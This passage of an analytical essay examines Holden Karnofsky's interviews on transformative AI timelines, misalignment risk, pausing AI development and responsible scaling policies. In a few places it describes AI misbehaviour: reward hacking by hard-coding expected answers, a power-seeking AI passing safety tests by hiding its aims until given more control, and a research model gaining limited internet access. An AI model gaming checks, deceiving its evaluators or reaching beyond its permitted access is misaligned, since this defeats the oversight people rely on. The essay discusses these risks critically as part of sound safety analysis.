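A similar doubt about prediction helped keep Karnofsky away from AI in 2014. Patel read out a question Karnofsky had asked that year, about whether "the upper crust of humanity" had a record of figuring out such things. Karnofsky said he had believed at the time that nobody had ever said anything smart about events several decades away. After people looked into the historical record of long-range predictions, he came to think it was "fine". No one had shown they could predict the future precisely, but the record was not so bad that people should stop trying, and a funder used to hits-based giving could accept that uncertainty.

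Karnofsky therefore changed his mind for several reasons, and only the progress in AI was evidence about timing. As he learned more about alignment research and came to think better of forecasting, the risk looked like something a grantmaker could work on. Those two changes could have moved him from bed nets to AI even if his expected date had stayed the same.

### The forecasting inputs

Karnofsky gave Patel four inputs to his forecast. One was a comparison of what AI systems can do now with what they could do 10 and 50 years ago. The language model Minerva, for instance, had solved about half of a set of difficult mathematics problems with little specialised training. The other three included numbers, which he had combined into an overall estimate in *AI Timelines* in 2021.

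| Basis of the estimate | Chance by 2036 | Chance by 2060 | Chance by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey of AI researchers | about 20% | about 50% | about 70% |
| Biological anchors | over 10% | about 50% (by 2055) | about 80% |
| Time and effort spent on AI so far | 8% | 13% | 20% |
| Karnofsky's overall view | over 10% | about 50% | about two-thirds |

The survey row does not show that a minority of the researchers, who answered a slightly different question, gave much later dates. Karnofsky also suspected that researchers had not thought very hard about the matter. He compared relying on them alone to asking oil companies to forecast climate change.

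The estimate from time and effort considers only how long people have been trying, with how many researchers and how much computing power, and that they have not yet succeeded. It does not consider what AI systems can do. The field dates from 1956, and investment has risen so steeply that most of the effort has been recent. Karnofsky told Patel that the world "has not been trying very hard for very long", so its failure up to then was weak evidence that success was far off. He used the estimate to argue against excessive scepticism, not as a forecast. As a forecast, it would contradict his claim that transformative AI is more likely than not this century.

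Karnofsky discloses that Open Philanthropy produced many of the reports behind these figures. Outside experts reviewed several of them. He also acknowledges that no field of experts exists to confirm or reject the overall conclusion. He thinks it would be a mistake to wait for such a field, since a consensus might take decades to form and transformative AI might arrive by then.

### Biological anchors

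Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, wrote up the biological anchors forecast in a 2020 report. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* describes the report as "informal" and 169 pages long. Cotra asks how much it would cost to train an AI system as large as a human brain to do the hardest things people do, and when someone will be able to afford it.

The method, which Karnofsky explains in *Forecasting transformative AI*, starts by treating each connection between brain cells as equivalent to one parameter, or adjustable number, in an AI model. The brain has about 100 trillion connections, and GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, less than 0.2% as many. Cotra then assumes that transformative AI would have to be ten times the size of the brain, in case artificial systems are less efficient.

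The next step is to estimate the cost of training. AI systems learn by trial and error, and a million attempts at a task that takes a week cost far more than a million attempts at one that takes a second. Reviewers found this the most contentious part of the report because some long tasks break down into short ones. For example, a system that has learned to add one good sentence to an unfinished essay may be able to write the whole essay. Training a model ten times the size of the brain on long tasks would have cost around a million trillion dollars in 2021. Cotra projects how fast computing will get cheaper and how much companies will be able to spend, eventually $1 trillion or more. The forecast date is when companies can afford the training.

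Patel wondered whether a calculation with so many steps was any better than a science-fiction writer's guess. He said several inputs were uncertain by orders of magnitude, and there might be a ninth or tenth step nobody had thought of. Karnofsky replied that the details mattered less than some simple observations. He said that no AI system had yet done as much computation per second as a human brain, which would help to explain why none could do everything a human does, and that systems of that size would probably be affordable this century on almost any definition. A later post makes the same defence in its title, *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*.

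This method tolerates large errors in its inputs. If the price of computing halves every two and a half years, an estimate that is wrong by a factor of a thousand moves the date by only about 25 years. The method is less reliable if it leaves out a necessary step. Karnofsky concedes that it treats computing power as the main obstacle, when the hard part may be finding a way for an AI system to practise the key tasks a huge number of times. The recent advances in mathematics fit this concern, because a computer can easily check a proof, which lets a model make many attempts, while much of science has no such check.

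Patel then raised Eliezer Yudkowsky's question of whether anyone had ever correctly predicted the timing of a new AI capability from a comparison with biology. Karnofsky thought the question uninformative because few people had tried to predict AI milestones by any method. He also said he was only claiming that something transformative was more likely than not within a century, and that Yudkowsky's own way of predicting the end of the world had no record of success either. But he offered one possible example, the roboticist Hans Moravec, who he recalled had used biological comparisons to predict human-level AI around 2020. Karnofsky said that if it arrived by 2030, as he thought Yudkowsky might expect, people would look back on Moravec's prediction as the greatest technology prediction ever.

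The first of these replies is the best. Cotra's method gains no support from the fact that Yudkowsky's is also untested. The Moravec example counts as a success only if human-level AI does arrive soon, which is the point in dispute, and Moravec may also have been one lucky forecaster among many. Karnofsky claimed only that biological anchors "looks fine so far". He noted that AI training methods had begun to work well at about the time the systems reached the size of insect brains.

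### Forecasts in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly polls the closest thing to a broad panel of experts on these questions. In its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. To qualify, AI must outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Assuming that AGI comes this century, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The median among superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events, was 2047.

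Multiplying these chances gives roughly 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. These figures are approximate, because the median answers to two questions need not come from the same people, but they are close to Karnofsky's 2021 estimate. His estimate was also for an easier milestone, since AI could automate science without being able to do every office job.

The panel answered in April and May 2026, before a wave of AI results in mathematics that summer and autumn, and its dates may already be too late. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked 18 months of forecasts against events and found that experts had underestimated the pace of progress and superforecasters had underestimated it even more. In December 2024, the median guess in a survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would not solve a mathematical problem of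 the Millennium Prize kind until about 2054. AI appears to have solved one in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Most forecasters did better on the economy, correctly expecting no large effect on output or employment by now.

People who work on AI or follow it closely tend to give much earlier dates. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, sees a 1 in 3 chance that AI powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year without a slowdown (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). Lifland, Halstead and colleagues expect that in 2027 there will be AI that companies would prefer to a team of the world's best human researchers (2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*).

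Patel's views have changed considerably since he raised small doubts with Karnofsky. In 2025 he gave a 60% chance of AGI by 2040, according to the Limitless Podcast. In early 2026 he would still have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

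Mathematics was a large part of the reason Patel changed his mind. He accepts that AI has mostly solved well-defined problems and has not opened up new areas of mathematics. But he thinks this limitation matters less in AI research, where a company mainly wants to know which training recipe works and can do without a theory of why. He thinks much of the progress in AI research comes from persistence and from connecting known ideas, which current models do well. The comparison is plausible, though Epoch AI's failed attempt to get two models to match a recent human training method counts against it. Patel's change of mind is still more informative than another prediction from a long-standing believer, because he had spent the previous year and a half arguing that the models' poor ability to learn held back their usefulness, as he recalls in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*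 (Patel, 2026).

Two weeks after that essay, he hosted a discussion between Daniel Kokotajlo, one of Lifland's co-authors, and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo gave a chance of more than 50% that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Erdil gave about 20%. Erdil doubts that AI systems could keep improving themselves for long on a fixed supply of computing power.

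Forecasts of dates this close are unstable. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) shows that Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their forecasts later during 2025 and then earlier again in 2026. Karnofsky's claim about the century can hold despite changes of that size. Even Erdil, the more sceptical guest, has a median date of 2040 for full automation, 20 years earlier than 2060, the date by which Karnofsky in 2021 gave transformative AI an even chance of arriving.

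## What to do about it, and the case for stopping

Karnofsky argued that AI that can do the work of scientists may arrive within decades, but he was less confident about what to do about it. He told Klein he wished he had a better answer, and said that most attempts to help could turn out either really good or really bad.

### Misaligned AI, a careless race and lock-in

Karnofsky's main fear was misaligned AI, and on the Dwarkesh Podcast he explained how developers could create it by accident. They train AI systems by trial and error, encouraging some behaviours and discouraging others. If they rewarded a system whenever money reached their bank account, it might become so good at making money that it disrupted the whole world to get more, without automatically weighing whether that was good.

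Patel suggested that an AI clever enough to overpower humanity might be too sensible to want to, since many smart people have nuanced goals and have thought hard about how to do good. Karnofsky replied that a lot of smart people are not like that. He cited the orthogonality thesis, which he associated with Yudkowsky and which holds that a system can pursue even the stupidest goal with great intelligence. He also did not expect AI to repeat human moral progress. Much of that progress came from people getting to know others they had stereotyped and feared, and he thought it helped that humans have a lot in common. An AI might reflect carefully on its goals and still want things of no value to us.

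This answers Patel, but it shows only that good goals are not guaranteed. Finding out how often training goes wrong takes experiments, and by 2025 Karnofsky had real examples. He described "reward hacking" to 80,000 Hours, in which a model asked to write an app might put the expected answers directly in the code so that the app seems to work. This is a small-scale version of the bank-account mistake, but it is much weaker evidence that AI will try to seize power. Karnofsky thought there was roughly a 50% chance of things going well even if the world stayed reckless.

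He also feared a careless race. He told Klein that if people with humanitarian values were busy with other issues, those who were least careful and most eager to win might end up running the world. He hoped instead for what the philosopher Toby Ord calls the long reflection, in which civilisation takes time to make moral progress before it builds anything vast.

Lock-in could make either mistake permanent. Asked how likely lock-in was if transformative AI arrived, Karnofsky said "a quarter, a third, a half, something like that" and added that he was making up numbers. Multiplying those numbers by his 2021 estimate of about two-thirds for transformative AI this century gives a chance of lock-in between one in six and one in three. The strong form of his thesis depends on lock-in, so by his own rough figures it is more likely false than true. This is consistent with his claim that this *could*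 be the most important century, but his "more than 50-50" refers only to whether transformative AI arrives.

Patel wondered whether alignment research might itself lock in flawed human values. Karnofsky said its purpose was to avoid handing the world to systems with accidental goals, which would also lock in those goals. He admitted that people in charge of obedient AI could still lock in a terrible future. He thought a few things might be worth locking in, such as a rule that no one person may ever hold all the power.

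### Digital people

The stakes are easiest to see with digital people. Karnofsky argued that they are possible because a computer could in principle process information as a brain does, turning the same inputs into the same outputs. He wasn't certain anyone would manage it, but he told Klein he didn't see why not.

Klein feared that the people in control of digital beings would treat them badly. He recalled the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang telling him that we would make a sentient AI that we could cause to suffer long before we made one that could kill us all. Klein, who is vegan, pointed to how people treat animals and said it would be even harder to see a digital being as kin than to see a cow that way. Karnofsky agreed that it might go badly. His own work offered a little hope, since campaigns that Open Philanthropy helped to fund had persuaded nearly every major American grocer and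 fast-food company to promise to stop using eggs from caged hens, though only after the industry had kept hens in cages for decades.

Karnofsky described to Patel a happier world in which people eventually decided that some AI systems deserved rights, perhaps including a vote. Patel asked how voting could work among beings that can copy themselves. If one digital person became two, and the number of copies kept doubling, there would be more than a billion voters after 30 doublings. Karnofsky said society would have to limit how many copies anyone could make or how many could vote. Both limits are uncomfortable if the copies are people, because the first restricts something like having children and the second denies some people a vote.

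Karnofsky did not try to solve this. He had a modest idea of success, in which AI systems behave as intended, no government or person controls them all, and life keeps improving roughly as it has for two centuries. Later generations, who he hoped would be wiser, could settle the rest. Patel doubted that humans could stay in charge for thousands of years, and compared the plan to chimpanzees hoping to keep humans as their tools. Karnofsky conceded much of Patel's point when he answered that humans might come to share the world with AI.

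### Klein's case for stopping

Klein asked, "So should we maybe just not?" Karnofsky said that if it were up to him, the world would move slowly and deliberately, and a lot of people would help decide whether to go ahead before anything irreversible happened. But he said the economic incentives were very strong, and he did not think it was viable for the whole world to stop working on AI. He also expected great benefits from AI.

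Klein then made the opposing case at length. Karnofsky kept saying that the future might be wonderful or terrible, and the terrible versions included human extinction and the enslavement of digital beings. Klein contrasted this with the outlook of the novelist Richard Powers, who wants humanity to keep its technology but live more closely with nature. Klein argued that the world could run on solar power within 30 to 50 years if it chose to, and that perhaps people should "chill a little bit, share a bit more, protect the climate" instead of taking an enormous gamble.

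Karnofsky gave two replies, one about poverty and one about whether the choice existed. Many people still lacked enough food and basic health care, and he did not think their lives would improve without more growth. He was also nervous about an economy with no growth, because one person could then gain only at another's expense.

Klein drew the opposite conclusion from poverty. He said the world already had the means to feed everyone, and that vaccinating poorer countries against COVID-19 would take a couple of billion dollars and a good global effort. Rich countries could easily afford this, but it was not going to happen. He argued that people would bring the same short-sightedness and lack of compassion to a world of explosive growth, where mistakes could be far worse. He was asking why anyone should want to give humanity that chance.

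Karnofsky pointed to the progress of the last few hundred years, but eventually agreed that people might not be able to manage a world changing so fast. He did not want his role to be stopping people from building technology that addressed real problems, and he saw no promising way to stop them.

Klein makes the stronger argument in the exchange about poverty. Stopping one kind of AI would not end growth, at least for a long time, and poor countries can grow by adopting technology that rich ones already have. Karnofsky thinks growth will eventually stagnate without AI, so a permanent ban might leave future generations much worse off. That objection is weaker against a delay of ten or twenty years, which is closer to what Karnofsky said he wanted.

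### Whether "it's coming anyway" is an answer

Karnofsky's other reply, that a halt was not an option, is a prediction about what the world will do. A halt could still be right, and campaigning for one could still be useful, since a campaign can aim to make such predictions false. But the prediction is relevant to what a grantmaker should fund. Open Philanthropy looked for problems that were important, neglected and tractable, meaning that it could see something useful to do, and he thought stopping AI was not tractable. He and Klein did not discuss options between a worldwide halt and carrying on, such as legal limits on the largest systems.

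Events in 2026 partly test the prediction. OpenAI announced a two-week pause of some of its reinforcement learning, a form of trial-and-error training, on 18 August, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules...*. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI reports that it also stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. A leading company can therefore stop while competing hard, at least when something specific has gone wrong. But these pauses involved one company and lasted about two weeks at most, so they are little evidence that many companies would stop for years over a danger that had not yet appeared.

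Karnofsky made a fuller argument to 80,000 Hours in an interview recorded in July 2025. He disagreed with the many people who see the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which every company would like to slow down but none dares to go first, because he thought too many of the companies do not want to slow down. He said that Anthropic's rivals would be delighted if it withdrew, and that progress would slow only slightly even if everyone who shared his fears stayed away from AI companies. He still thought that if everyone agreed with him, the world would probably pause and demand a strong safety case before going further.

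If he is right, appeals to the companies' shared interest will fail. But the argument strengthens the case for regulation, because a law can bind a company that does not want to slow down. Karnofsky accepts that AI cannot become really safe without government action, but he thinks companies are easier to influence. His model is the campaign for cage-free eggs, where ten protesters could win a company's pledge to make a change that would have taken years to get through a legislature.

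His account of the past is less convincing. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, suggested that a slowdown might have been possible around 2019, when the few leading companies were run by people who worried about the risks. Karnofsky agreed that a slowdown would have had more effect then, but said it would have been less valuable because people were not doing much with the extra time. Yet he had told Patel that he was more optimistic if AI was further off, because the world was not ready and the researchers Open Philanthropy supported were very early in their careers.

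The claim about what rival companies want is also hard for outsiders to check, because it rests partly on private conversations. It also favours Karnofsky's employer, Anthropic. Wiblin put the Karnofsky family's stake in the company at tens or possibly hundreds of millions of dollars. Karnofsky called the concern about bias legitimate and said people should not simply trust him.

### Acting on an uncertain thesis

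Karnofsky wanted Open Philanthropy to take the thesis seriously without betting everything on it. It used worldview diversification to do this, dividing its money into buckets and spending each according to a different ethical outlook.

He used chickens to explain to Klein why this was needed. Open Philanthropy estimated that each dollar spent on cage-free campaigns spared several hens from life in a cage. If "several" means three, the $4,000 or so that saves a human life through bed nets could instead help 12,000 hens. Someone who values a hen at 1% of a human should then give everything to the hens, and someone who values it at a millionth should give them nothing. Karnofsky had no idea which figure was right and disliked both conclusions. A funder could transform farm animal welfare with 10% of its budget and spend the rest on people.

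Longtermism raises the same problem with larger numbers. Klein called it "mathematical moral blackmail" because, if trillions of people might live in the future, giving their lives even a tiny value outweighs anything one can do for people today. Karnofsky answered that Open Philanthropy would never be exclusively longtermist. He added that trying to leave future generations a healthy, fair society that makes good decisions did not sound nearly so crazy.

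The rewording makes longtermism more attractive but does not change the arithmetic. Dividing the money into buckets does limit the damage, but only by not following the arithmetic to its conclusion, and it does not determine how large each bucket should be. Klein quoted a 2018 update in which Open Philanthropy expected to give longtermist causes at least half of its available capital. Karnofsky told Patel that the more real and imminent transformative AI seemed, the more of the money should go to it. A better defence is that if AI could cause a catastrophe within decades, the people already alive are reason enough to act, so Klein's objection does not apply.

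Patel asked what Karnofsky would do if breaking a law would greatly improve the odds that AI went well. Karnofsky said he was "really not a fan" of letting ends justify means, and that coercion for some supreme goal had a terrible history. He likes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's idea of a moral parliament, and imagines several people with different ethical views trying to reach a deal. He looks for actions that are very good on one view and not too bad on the others. This is a strong presumption but not an absolute rule, since he said that in an extreme case he would have to ask how confident he really was.

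His later decision to work at an AI company is a hard case for that test. Some people think it is wrong to help build a technology you believe may destroy the world, whatever your purpose. They would consider taking such a job very bad, no matter how much good he thinks it does.

### Research, people and three months' warning

Karnofsky offered Klein two proposals that he thought would help in almost any scenario. One was alignment research. The other was finding and supporting more people who took the situation seriously and cared about what was best for humanity, not only for themselves.

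To test this, Patel asked whether anyone who saw the Industrial Revolution coming could have made it go better. Karnofsky suggested that Enlightenment thinkers had done something similar. Their questions about when citizens may overthrow a government must have seemed esoteric compared with the needs of the poor, yet their ideas about rights spread with Britain's influence. Patel objected that they were not anticipating industrialization, and that someone who did might have had a worse political philosophy, like Karl Marx's. Karnofsky accepted that John Locke wrote because he thought the work worthwhile at any time. The example therefore supports doing work that is useful whether or not a great change is coming, but it does not show that people can foresee such a change and prepare for it.

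People who become convinced that AI matters often want to help their own country or favourite company build it first. Karnofsky called this the competition frame and was wary of it. He preferred the caution frame, in which everyone works together to avoid building something that gets out of control. Patel argued that if the second company is always close behind the first, it makes sense to boost the company that cares most about safety. Karnofsky agreed that the competitors would probably be close together, but thought this made cooperation more important.

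Patel then imagined a call warning that within three months a company would deploy a model that might lead to artificial general intelligence. Karnofsky found this extremely scary. He said that philanthropy works by helping fields grow over decades, and that a lot of his response would be "flailing around and freaking out". But he would probably try to devise a reasonable test of whether the system was safe. If it proved dangerous, he would use the result to argue for a broad slowdown in AI research.

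This is a more practical answer to Klein's question than the one he got, because it treats a slowdown as something that evidence might bring about. Its weak point is the test, since an AI that wanted power could pass any test that looked only for bad behaviour. Karnofsky later told 80,000 Hours that the best strategy for such an AI might be to do nothing suspicious and wait while people put it in charge of more and more.

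### The OpenAI grant

Open Philanthropy had already tried to influence a leading AI company by giving OpenAI $30 million. Patel raised the grant as an example of giving that might do harm. As Karnofsky described it, the charge against OpenAI was that it had sped up AI and added to the hype, leaving less time to prepare. He agreed that faster progress was bad, all else equal. But he thought OpenAI had set some important precedents and was probably more interested in the risks than whatever company would have existed in its place.

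He also defended the grant separately from the company. The deal included a seat on OpenAI's board for a few years, which let Open Philanthropy help with governance at a crucial early stage. Karnofsky held a seat for four years. This is a reasonable motive, but he gave Patel no example of a decision the seat had changed, and nobody can observe the company that might have taken OpenAI's place. The published transcript garbles his overall verdict on the grant, but he did say he disagreed with calling it a net negative.

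Earlier in the conversation, Karnofsky had mentioned his family's work on GPT-3, an OpenAI model, but he did not bring it up again when they discussed the grant. In 2025, he told 80,000 Hours that he had opinions about what had happened at OpenAI but did not want to discuss them. He had also become less positive about using unusual governance structures to restrain AI companies. He had once hoped these structures would be hard to undo, but had since seen how they could go wrong in unexpected ways and cause a backlash.

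### Responsible scaling policies

By the time of an earlier interview with 80,000 Hours, Karnofsky had a four-part plan: alignment research, standards and monitoring, a successful and careful AI lab, and information security. The third part moves towards the competition frame he had resisted with Patel. In 2025 he went further and said that Anthropic should care a lot about winning the race. He argued that a leading company can make safety measures cheap enough for rivals to copy, press them to be more responsible, and tell the world what the most powerful systems do.

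The standards are closer to his answer about three months' warning. He told 80,000 Hours that whatever risk people fear most, they should be able to agree on measuring it before they deploy a system. In 2023, he had worked with METR and Paul Christiano on what became responsible scaling policies. Under such a policy, a company decides in advance what protections it will need once its AI can do certain dangerous things. For instance, if a model could help an ordinary person make a biological weapon, the company would have to make its safeguards hard to get around.

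These policies were meant to push companies to prepare and to give regulators something to build on. Karnofsky says the push has worked at Anthropic, where the security team got more staff after pointing out that it could not otherwise meet the new policy. Many people took the policies as promises to stop if the protections were not ready, but he says that was never the intention. METR's original materials let a company continue if its competitors were going ahead with equally capable and equally unprotected models, provided it was open about what was happening.

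In July 2025, before he led development of the 2026 version of Anthropic's policy, Karnofsky wanted the company to keep ambitious but achievable targets, drop some of the language about pausing alone, and make some commitments vaguer so that it could adapt them. He reasoned that a company that stops while others continue gives up its influence and may barely reduce the risk. But a policy based on that reasoning offers the least protection when several companies are racing with unsafe systems. Someone who got Patel's three-month warning would still have to persuade the other companies, or a government, to stop.
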